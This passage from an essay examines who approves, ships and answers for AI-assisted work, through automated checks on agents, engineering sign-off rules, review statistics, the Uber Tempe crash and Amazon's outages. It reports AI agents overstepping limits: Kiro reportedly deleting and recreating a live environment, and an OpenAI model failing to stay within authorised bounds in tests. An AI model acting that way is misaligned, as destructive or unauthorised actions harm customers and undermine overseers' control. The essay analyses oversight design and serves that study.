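The case for replacing the person is therefore strong for routine prompts that people hardly read, and much weaker for decisions that depend on what someone wanted. A company could have the automated check examine every action, and have the engineer approve the plan and decide what to do about blocked actions.

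This would leave the engineer with about 17 actions to consider instead of 2,000, and more than half of them would be harmful. At five minutes each, they would take her less than an hour and a half. In the earlier post's test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, it would block about eight of the bank's 1,990 harmless actions. It would also block about nine of the 10 harmful ones. These rates come from different tests, so the real numbers could be quite different.

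But she could also undo the benefit by releasing blocked actions. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46% of the overreach that the AI model referred to them. If the engineer released the same share of the nine harmful actions that were blocked, about four would go ahead. Including the one that the automated check missed, about five of the 10 would get through, compared with one if the blocks had stood. An engineer probably wouldn't release dangerous commands as readily as Yan's participants approved a lounge pass, but the bank should still require her to give a reason before releasing a blocked action, and shouldn't let her release it with the same tap she uses for everything else.

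The automated check could also make the plan check more useful. Developers assume a plan accurately reflects what the agent did because comparing the two takes too long. Software can do some of that comparison. If the approved plan names three folders, the bank can block any deletion outside them and require the agent to submit a new plan to the engineer. She would still have to judge whether the plan named the right folders.

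For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. One more ordinary prompt at three in the morning would give the engineer little chance to do that. She would need time to open the backup folder before deciding, and permission to leave the disk nearly full until someone who knows what is in it wakes up.

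## Deciding that the work is ready to ship

The last of the five tasks is deciding, after review, whether the work is good enough to use. The release authority, a named person or body, must make this decision before the work goes into use. Unlike a reviewer, who reports defects, the release authority accepts the risk that remains.

Suppose testers find three faults in the infusion pump's new screen. A label overlaps a button, the screen loads slowly on older pumps, and a nurse who is entering a dose when an alarm sounds has to start again. Even if the testers are right about all three, the launch decision also depends on the old screen's faults, some of which may be worse. Someone has to weigh the harm of launching against the harm of waiting, and being good at finding faults doesn't give a tester the authority to do that.

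Someone also has to consider the work as a whole. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners who build software with AI or put AI into their products. One of them, a consultant on underwater robots, said that a customer's idea of one-button operation would have to be split into 250 testable parts. If each part works 99.9% of the time, the parts fail independently and a mission needs all of them, about 22% of missions will fail (1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 0.22), even if a reviewer has correctly passed each part.

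### From criteria to a decision

At the pump maker, the quality manager, who is the release authority, should write down the release criteria before the AI writes any code. For example, the screen must reject every dose above the maximum in 3,000 simulated entries. As with the pass mark for a model, setting the criteria early keeps the results from influencing them. Some organisations start using AI before they have set their rules. The head of a digital platform at a national ministry told Bosch and colleagues that 94% of the staff use generative AI every day, while the policies on it are still being written.

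The team then gathers evidence for each criterion, recording who produced it and which version of the screen they tested. The version matters because an agent can rewrite a file between the last test and the launch.

Testing can't confirm every criterion. One architect of driver-assistance systems aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a company would need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, which would take one car about 34,000 years. The release authority has to rely partly on arguments about the design, and should note this in the record.

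The record should list unresolved objections at the top, each with the objector's name and a written answer.

One named person then decides, though a committee can advise. That person can approve a limited release. For example, the quality manager might release the screen to only two hospitals, or only to wards where a pharmacist also checks each dose.

The record also includes instructions for undoing the release. The company might keep the old screen on every pump so that a hospital can switch back in ten minutes, and someone should test the switch before the launch. Switching back protects the next patient but doesn't help one who has already received the wrong dose. A release that could do permanent harm therefore needs stricter criteria or a smaller initial rollout.

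Finally, the approval should expire. The quality manager sets a date for a new decision, perhaps six months after launch, and lists events that would bring it forward, such as a wrong dose, a new type of pump or a change to the AI model that maintains the code. A new model has to pass the company's acceptance tests, but passing them shouldn't renew the approval automatically.

For the bank's server agent, the equivalent decision is whether the agent may work on live servers overnight. The engineer who approves one deletion at three in the morning isn't making that decision and probably can't reverse it.

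Test results can stop a launch that is only weeks away. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. It isn't clear from the public reporting who made the decision, whether OpenAI had set a pass mark beforehand, or what would lead it to reconsider. Another company that wanted to copy the arrangement would need to know whether a named official applied a written limit or senior executives changed their minds.

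### Responsible charge and the engineer's seal

American engineering has a much more exact standard for signing a design. Professional engineers, licensed by state boards, put a personal seal on certain plans and documents, and they may seal only work that was under their "responsible charge".

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), quotes the society's definition, which requires the engineer to take an active part in the work "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally, or supervise and control the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without taking part in the design does not meet this definition. It therefore excludes one of the most common meanings of "human in the loop", a person who approves the output at the end.

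States write their own rules. NCDOT (2026), North Carolina's transport department, lists that state's requirements in its ethics training. The quality manager who signed without reading page nine would meet few of them:

| What North Carolina requires | Could the quality manager show it? |
|---|---|
| Direct control and supervision of the work | No. The manager may never have seen the screen. |
| Full professional knowledge of the work | Probably not, without knowing what doses it accepts. |
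| Authority to change or reject the work, both in progress and when finished | Partly. The manager can delay the launch. |
| Ability to answer questions about the engineering decisions | No. The manager can't explain the missing dose limit. |
| Full responsibility for the work | On paper, by signing. |
| Records, such as calculations and drawings | Only the release form. |

The engineer has to show that they were in charge of the design, so an investigator doesn't have to prove that they neglected it. Few companies that claim to have a human in the loop accept anything like that burden of proof.

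The rules differ on how close the supervision must be. Georgia requires an engineer to interact daily with any unlicensed person who prepares the plans, and that person must be the engineer's employee. North Carolina's licensing board, NCBELS (2024), removed the word "employee" from its rule but kept the requirement for direct control and personal supervision. Neither rule is easy to apply to AI. If an AI system is a drawing tool, the engineer prepared the plan, but if it is more like an assistant, it is unclear whether it can meet Georgia's employee requirement.

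The *Model Rules* published by NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, are written for states to adopt. Under the 2016 edition, engineers may seal only documents that meet accepted engineering standards and protect the public. They may not seal work outside their competence or work that wasn't under their responsible charge. On a large project, one engineer may coordinate everything, but whoever was responsible for each technical part must seal that part. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers the public, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

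CSI (2024), an American institute for people who write construction specifications, explains that state laws typically require a seal only on certain documents but require a licensed professional to be in responsible charge of all design work, at every stage.

Some engineers break these rules. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, from a company that sells courses to engineers, lists sealing work done without direct supervision among the most common violations in Texas disciplinary cases in 2024–2025. NCEES (2026) has set up a working group on fraudulent seals. A seal, like any other signature, can therefore be applied without the oversight it implies, but boards have defined this offence and can punish it.

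### What the engineering bodies say about AI

NSPE's ethics board applied responsible charge to AI in one of five cases that NSPE (2025) announced in September. "Engineer A" used AI on two jobs for the same client. AI drafted a report on a groundwater contaminant, and the engineer checked the key facts against journal articles. AI also produced drawings for changes to the groundwater infrastructure, but the engineer gave these only a cursory review and made a few changes. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

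The board did not object to AI itself. It accepted the engineer's checks on the report, but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out citations. It found the use of AI on the plans unethical because the engineer hadn't maintained responsible charge before sealing them. The board said that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. It compared AI to an intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the result, and understand it before accepting it.

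A strict reader of NSPE's definition might have failed the report too, since AI drafted it and the engineer mostly checked it afterwards. But this engineer had gathered the material, refined the prompts and observed the site for over a year. So it isn't clear how much direction an engineer has to give an AI system, though a quick look at finished plans clearly isn't enough.

The board was less consistent about whether the engineer had to tell the client about using AI. In its discussion, it said that AI's contribution warranted disclosure under the profession's ethics code, but it concluded that the engineer had no duty to disclose it unless the contract required disclosure.

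NCEES adopted its own position in 2025, and the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes it on to engineers in that state. Under that position, licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility, may not use AI to work outside their competence, and must check its results independently before anyone uses them. They should also document the methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho board notes that this isn't Idaho law. NCEES wants state boards to write specific rules, and the boards will need to define an independent check, which shouldn't include asking the same AI model whether its drawing is correct.

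### Can software borrow the standard?

Much of the responsible charge standard would work for software. The pump maker could require whoever signs for the dosing code to have set its limits and followed its design, and to be able to explain any part that affects a dose. A second engineer could sign for the alarms. The company could test this by asking each engineer ten questions before the launch.

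Responsible charge doesn't replace the release authority, though. Someone who has directed a design for six months knows it well enough to answer for it but may be reluctant to find fault with it, so the company also needs someone detached enough to refuse to release it.

The pump maker would also have to choose where to apply the standard. Responsible charge depends on an engineer being able to follow the work as it develops, and agents may work too fast for that. The company could require it for the dosing code and the alarms, and leave the menu colours to ordinary review.

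The penalty is the hardest part to copy, because most software developers have no licence to lose. NCEES used to offer a licensing exam in software engineering but dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. Many states also exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so even the pump's hardware may never have needed a seal.

A licence also protects its holder. An engineer under pressure to approve a bad design can say that signing it could end their career, and the model rules give them a duty to report being overruled. A developer who refuses may just look difficult. A company can provide some of this protection by giving the signer a written right to refuse, a route to someone above the project, and a promise that refusing won't affect their pay. But the company can waive those rules in the week before a launch, when the signer most needs them.

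NSPE wants the law to go further and hold people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. It has also asked NIST to provide for a licensed or certified individual with the authority to approve or reject an AI project. NSPE represents the people who would get this work, so it has an interest in the proposal. A licence to design bridges is also weak evidence that someone can judge an AI model, and the profession's rule against working outside one's competence would disqualify many of its members.

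### Do approvals make releases safer?

Even a well-defined approval may not reduce failures. DORA, a research programme on how software teams perform, surveyed people in the industry before AI agents existed. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports the results. Some teams needed approval for their changes from a manager or change board outside the team, while others relied on review by colleagues or had no approval process. External approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed.

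A survey can't show that the boards caused the delays. A company may set up a board because its changes keep failing, which would hide any benefit. A board might also prevent a rare disaster without affecting the ordinary failure rate. Still, the finding gives managers a reason to doubt that a distant approver makes releases safer. It also fits NSPE's view that people who took no part in a design can't take charge of it by reviewing it.

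More recent evidence comes from a software company that sharply reduced human review. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which becomes part of the product's code when merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

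| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level among the 564 who were active for at least three months. AI may not account for all of this increase. The researchers' main estimate, which adjusts for company-wide changes, is 1.46 times the earlier level.

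Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose from about 11% to about 32%, so there were roughly nine times as many of them.

Yet reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, didn't become a larger share of the total. If lighter review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, developers would have had to undo more of it, so He and colleagues reasonably take the lack of an increase as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, however, because the company had loosened the review that a change must pass before merging.

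The flat revert rate is much weaker evidence that the code was as safe as before. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices the fault, and fewer people were reading the code. Some faults take months to appear, and AI-written changes increased fastest towards the end of the study. The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays flat, and reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level.

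Developers may also repair a fault instead of reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But their data didn't show which files each change affected, and they had no records of defects or incidents.

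The result also doesn't show that human review was useless. Automated review expanded at the same time and may have caught the faults that people would have caught. The remaining reviewers may also have concentrated on the riskiest changes. To find out what human review adds, the company would have to randomly choose which of a set of similar changes get human review, then count the faults that reach customers from each group.

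Other projects also release AI-assisted work with little human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source software, most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. These contributors are probably the least able to answer questions about the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations that work on AI, found a smaller difference. The share of pull requests reviewed by another person was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed this gap, so a few very productive people may account for much of it.

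### What a second signature adds

A company that worries about weak review may ask for a second signature, such as the senior sign-off that Amazon reportedly introduced. If two reviewers each catch 60% of defects and work independently, together they catch

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84, or 84%.

A second reviewer's signature is well worth having because, out of 100 defects, the first reviewer catches 60 and the second catches 24 of the remaining 40.

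But suppose both reviewers read the same AI-written summary instead of the code, and it leaves out 30 of the 100 defects. Neither reviewer can catch those 30. To catch 60 defects overall, each must find 60 of the 70 that the summary reveals, and so miss one in seven of them. If their misses are otherwise independent, both will miss about 1.4 of the 70, and together they will catch about 69. The second signature now adds nine defects instead of 24. More generally, if each reviewer catches a share d of all defects and the summary reveals a share v, together they catch

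2d − d²/v.

With d = 0.6, this gives 84% if the summary reveals everything, 69% if it reveals 70%, and 60% if it reveals 60%, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. However many reviewers read the same summary, they can't catch more than it reveals.

Reviewers may also be less careful because they know someone else is checking. If each catches only 35% of errors, two independent reviewers together catch about 58%, slightly less than one careful reviewer would alone. Adding a second reviewer reduces the share of errors caught whenever each catches less than about 37%.

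The second reviewer should therefore start from the code or the test results and write down what they find before reading the summary or the first reviewer's notes. The company can check whether the second review is worth the time by planting a few known faults and counting how many only the second reviewer catches.

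## Who answers when something goes wrong

When AI-assisted work hurts someone, the easiest person to blame is usually the last one who touched it. At the bank, the log contains the name of the engineer who approved the deletion at three in the morning. It probably doesn't contain the names of the people who gave the agent access to the backups, or of the manager who decided that one engineer could cover the night. If the bank never defined the engineer's job beyond "human in the loop", it can decide after the loss that the job included catching this mistake.

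### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares someone in the engineer's position to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise hurt the driver. A person who works with a highly automated system can similarly absorb blame, even if they had little control over what the system did. But unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects a human, the moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as a summary of the idea from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, points out. This can happen accidentally or intentionally.

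Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. One was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the valve a command to close. The operators thought the valve was closed, and the leak continued for more than two hours. They made a serious mistake, but whoever designed the light contributed to it.

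A company can more easily shift blame to an employee whose role is undefined. It can count the same employee as its protection against bad code, bad data and bad access settings, then say after an accident that she should have caught whichever of these went wrong. A written duty, such as "check that another copy exists before approving a deletion", is narrower, and the employee can show that she carried it out.

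A few case studies can show that blame sometimes moves this way, but not how often. A careless operator in a moral crumple zone can deserve some of the blame and still end up with other people's share.

### How people divide blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary and a secondary driver shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. But when a person and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Both would be at fault if, for example, the car's software failed to brake for a pedestrian and the person in the driver's seat failed to take over.

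Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars. They warn against letting juries set safety standards for these cars case by case, and suggest that national laws may work better. However, their participants judged short hypothetical cases, while a real jury hears witnesses and can spend weeks learning how a car's design contributed to a crash.

One such jury decided *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 the federal jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.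 The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The driver received the larger share of the fault, as the experiments would lead one to expect, though nobody knows what the right split would have been. The $200 million also makes it hard to argue that this jury was lenient with the manufacturer. The verdict at least shows that a court can hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible for the same crash.

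### Uber's test car in Tempe

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the only operator, sat in the driver's seat. She was a human on the loop, because the car drove itself while she was supposed to watch and take over if necessary.

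The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It includes this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and predicts that she will stay still. |
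| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times. |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle again, fully in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her. The software suppresses braking for one second. |
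| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel. The car is travelling at 39 mph. |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go next, but it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. So it tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk in front of the car.

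The braking design made things worse. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It didn't alert the operator at the start of that second. If it then calculated that it couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. At the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, each second of full braking would take about 16 mph off the car's speed.

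The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said the two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes weren't designed to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but an independent track test also showed that the standard car would avoid the pedestrian or slow down significantly.

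### The operator and the company

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. For 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. A streaming service's records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

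Vasquez told the investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The question is fair for the last second, but an attentive operator wouldn't have needed to wait for the software's alert. The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

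Uber had made it less likely that anyone would be attentive. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. It said the new tablet had made recording easier. But a lone operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice the danger or tell her to put her phone away.

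Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely watched the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, it still caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Since managers usually checked only after someone reported a problem, other operators may well have broken the rule without being caught.

The five tasks were divided roughly like this:

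| Task | Who held it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Setting intent | Uber's self-driving division | It tested at up to 45 mph, at night, with software that made no allowance for people crossing mid-block. |
| Protecting users | The head of operations, who also had the duties of a safety manager | The division had no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was to assess the risk. |
| Choosing models | Uber's self-driving division | It used its own system with Volvo's emergency braking switched off, and didn't fully replace that protection. |
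| Verifying plans | Vasquez, who could see how the car was driving but not what it had predicted | She wasn't watching the road. |
| Deciding readiness to ship | Uber's self-driving division | It went ahead with one operator per car, in a state with no process for approving such tests on safety grounds. |

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to pay too little attention to a system because it rarely fails. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

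This ranking isn't a division of legal fault. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its accident reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona soon after the crash (Meyer, 2019). A prosecutor from another county, who took the case because the local office had worked with Uber, then wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She did not explain in the letter how she reached this conclusion (Polk, 2019).

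Vasquez's case went back to local prosecutors, who charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* quotes a prosecutor telling the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

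Watching the road was the operator's main job, as the prosecutor said, but Uber's procedures also required her to monitor the driving system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and report unusual events on the tablet.

Tempe therefore only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had working brakes, a clear view and enough time, and she broke a rule she knew about. But she was the only person convicted over a crash that her employer had contributed to in several ways. Uber's later changes show how much it could have done. It brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing its own. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

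### Amazon and "user error"

In 2026, Amazon and the press argued about outages in which nobody was hurt, but the question was again whether to blame a person or the system around them.

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that in mid-December 2025 engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and for 13 hours customers could not use a tool for examining their cloud costs. In March 2026 the newspaper reported a series of outages at Amazon's online shop, some of which an internal note linked to AI-assisted changes.

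Amazon published a rebuttal after each report. The two sides disagree on several points:

| Question | Press reports | Amazon's statements |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the December outage? | Kiro deleted and recreated a live environment. | User error: someone had misconfigured an access role. |
| How serious was it? | It lasted 13 hours, though employees called the outages small. | It was "extremely limited", affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers enquired about it. |
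| Was there a second AI-related outage at AWS? | Yes, according to employees, with a different AI tool. | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". |
| Did AI cause the March outages? | An internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. | Only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. |
| Must senior engineers now approve AI-assisted changes? | Yes, if a junior or mid-level engineer makes them. | No. Amazon introduced no such rule. |

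Amazon later denied that there had been a second AWS outage, which seems to conflict with its first reply to the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error". It told the newspaper that the second incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". The denial and the first reply may be consistent if the incident affected only an internal system, but a reader of the denial could easily conclude that nothing had happened.

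Both accounts of what caused the December outage could be true. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. The access explains how Kiro could delete it, but not why it did. An engineer might have looked for a less drastic repair. Amazon hasn't published enough detail for an outsider to judge.

It is also unclear who the "user" in "user error" was. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If the engineer had set up those permissions, the error was the engineer's, but if someone else had set them up without the engineer's knowledge, the error was that person's.

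Two approvals might have prevented the outage. Amazon says Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action. Employees told the newspaper that a second person would normally have to approve such changes, but that the engineers hadn't required this in either incident. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This suggests the second approval had been a custom that engineers could skip, at least in some cases.

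As for the five tasks, the engineers presumably told Kiro what to fix, and it was up to them to check its plan. According to employees, managers had set a wider goal by asking for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Someone at Amazon had also decided that AI tools were ready to work on live systems with the same permissions as their operators. The public accounts don't name anyone responsible for the customers. "User error" describes, at most, a mistake in checking the plan or setting the access, and leaves out the decisions that made the mistake possible.

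The March outages had more visible effects. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 people complained about one of them on an outage-tracking website, and that customers couldn't check out or see prices. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the internal note mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

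In the one incident that Amazon says involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but this time it added that its own systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. This explanation is more useful because it gives someone other than the engineer something to fix.

If Amazon had introduced the reported sign-off rule, a senior engineer who relied on the same wiki might have approved the same change. Senior engineers approving dozens of changes a day would also be prone to approval fatigue, and they would be the next to be blamed.

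### Responsibility for the whole process

Financial regulators have tended to deal with this problem by making people responsible for a whole process, as the American guidance on model risk does. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, has gone further. Since May 2024 it has expected banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk if they use their own approved models to calculate their capital requirements.

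There is a good practical argument for this. The bank's engineer can improve only her own detection rate, and probably not by much at three in the morning. A manager in charge of the whole process can give the agent less to do, restrict its access and give the engineer more time.

The British rules on senior managers show how a regulator can make such a duty enforceable. They began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis and a series of scandals in which regulators had struggled to hold executives to account, and now cover most financial firms. They work in four steps:

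1. The regulator must approve a person before they take one of the most senior jobs.
2. A written statement sets out what that person is responsible for.
3. A bank also keeps a map showing how responsibilities fit together across the organisation, so that a gap between two managers is easier to see.
4. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

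The last step matters most for fairness because it means a manager isn't automatically guilty when something goes wrong in their area. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before it came into force.

A case at the British bank TSB shows how this works for technology, though it didn't involve AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He was responsible for managing the supplier that built and ran the system. The regulator found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier adequately, which included getting enough assurance that it was ready.

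The regulator fined Abarca for managing the work poorly, which it could do even if he hadn't caused a particular technical fault. The same approach would help if a British bank's AI agent deleted the only copy of its customer records. The regulator could look up who was responsible for technology and ask what that person had done to limit the agent's access, instead of starting with the engineer who tapped "approve".

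A company outside finance can copy the written statements and the map, but it has no regulator to approve its managers or fine them. Even in finance, regulators have penalised few people under these rules. This may be because managers have become more careful, or because it is hard to prove that they failed to take reasonable steps.

### Does naming someone create a scapegoat?

A named person may simply be a scapegoat the company chose in advance. The company has a reason to pick somebody expendable. Colleagues may stop worrying about a risk once someone else is named as responsible for it, and the named person may be tempted to hide early signs of trouble. Even a senior manager can be a scapegoat. A critic might ask why TSB's technology chief should face a personal penalty for a move that the bank's board had also approved.

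The usual reply is that a duty is fair only if the person has the authority, information and time to carry it out. Tempe is a good test because, at first sight, Vasquez had all three. She could brake at any time, she could see the road, and she would have had two to four seconds to react. By this standard, it was fair to expect her to stop the car.

But those few seconds came after more than half an hour in which the car had mostly needed no help, and Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Like Bainbridge, the NTSB concluded from the research that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. An operator may therefore have enough time to react to any single danger but be unable to stay alert for a whole shift. The reply needs, as a fourth condition, some evidence that people can do the job for as long as it lasts.

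The limits of human attention don't excuse Vasquez's use of her phone, which she could have left in her bag. It was fair to hold her responsible for breaking the rule against phone use, but not for Uber's decisions to remove the second operator and suppress the braking, because she had no authority over them. If she had followed the rule and missed Herzberg because her mind had wandered, the case against her would have been much weaker, but the case against Uber would have been just as strong.

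The condition about information should cover what a person could reasonably have found out, as well as what they knew. Uber's managers didn't know that Vasquez was watching her phone, but they had a camera pointing at her. If ignorance were a complete defence, managers would have a good reason never to watch the recordings. The British test of "reasonable steps" applies this standard, which is partly why Abarca couldn't rely on what the supplier had told him.

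With these changes, the reply answers the scapegoat objection fairly well, and it is a reason to name senior people rather than junior ones. The bank's head of technology can't check every deletion, but has months to decide what the agent may touch, can demand a list of folders with no second copy, and can keep the agent switched off until the list arrives. The engineer on call has none of these powers. She can fairly be held responsible for reading the prompt and following a written rule about backups, if the bank gives her time to do so, but not for the safety of the whole arrangement.

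The reply doesn't stop a company from naming a junior employee anyway, or from giving a manager powers that can't be used in practice. Compensation also shouldn't depend on finding an individual who meets all the conditions. If a company has given nobody the means to prevent a harm, the company itself should answer for it. The customers whose records the bank lost shouldn't have to wait for compensation while the bank works out which employee to blame.

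## Writing the responsibilities down and testing that they work

A company can settle everyone's duties in advance by writing the five tasks into one document before the AI starts work.

The hospital in the following example is invented, and so are its staff and its numbers. It uses an AI agent to redesign the screen on which doctors order medicines. Once the new screen is in use, the agent maintains it by adding drugs and fixing faults. The hospital's original policy was one sentence: "A human reviews all AI changes." It replaces the sentence with this table:

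| | Setting intent | Protecting users | Choosing models | Verifying plans | Deciding readiness to ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-holder | Chief pharmacist | Patient safety lead | Clinical software manager | Software engineer on duty | Medical director |
| Decision | What the screen must do, which doses it must reject and what the agent may not change | Which harms would justify stopping, and when to stop | Which version of which model may do this work | Whether the agent may carry out a plan that affects doses, allergies or warnings | Whether the screen may go into use, on which wards and until what date |
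| Evidence supplied | A year of reports on ordering errors; the hospital's dosing rules | A trial with doctors and nurses; complaints from patients and staff | Results of the hospital's own tests, which another team ran | The plan, the proposed code, the test results and a list of affected medicines | Test results for this exact version; open objections; proof that wards can switch back |
| Time allowed | Two weeks | Three weeks, then an hour a day | Ten working days per version | At least 30 minutes per plan, and at most six plans a day | Two working days |
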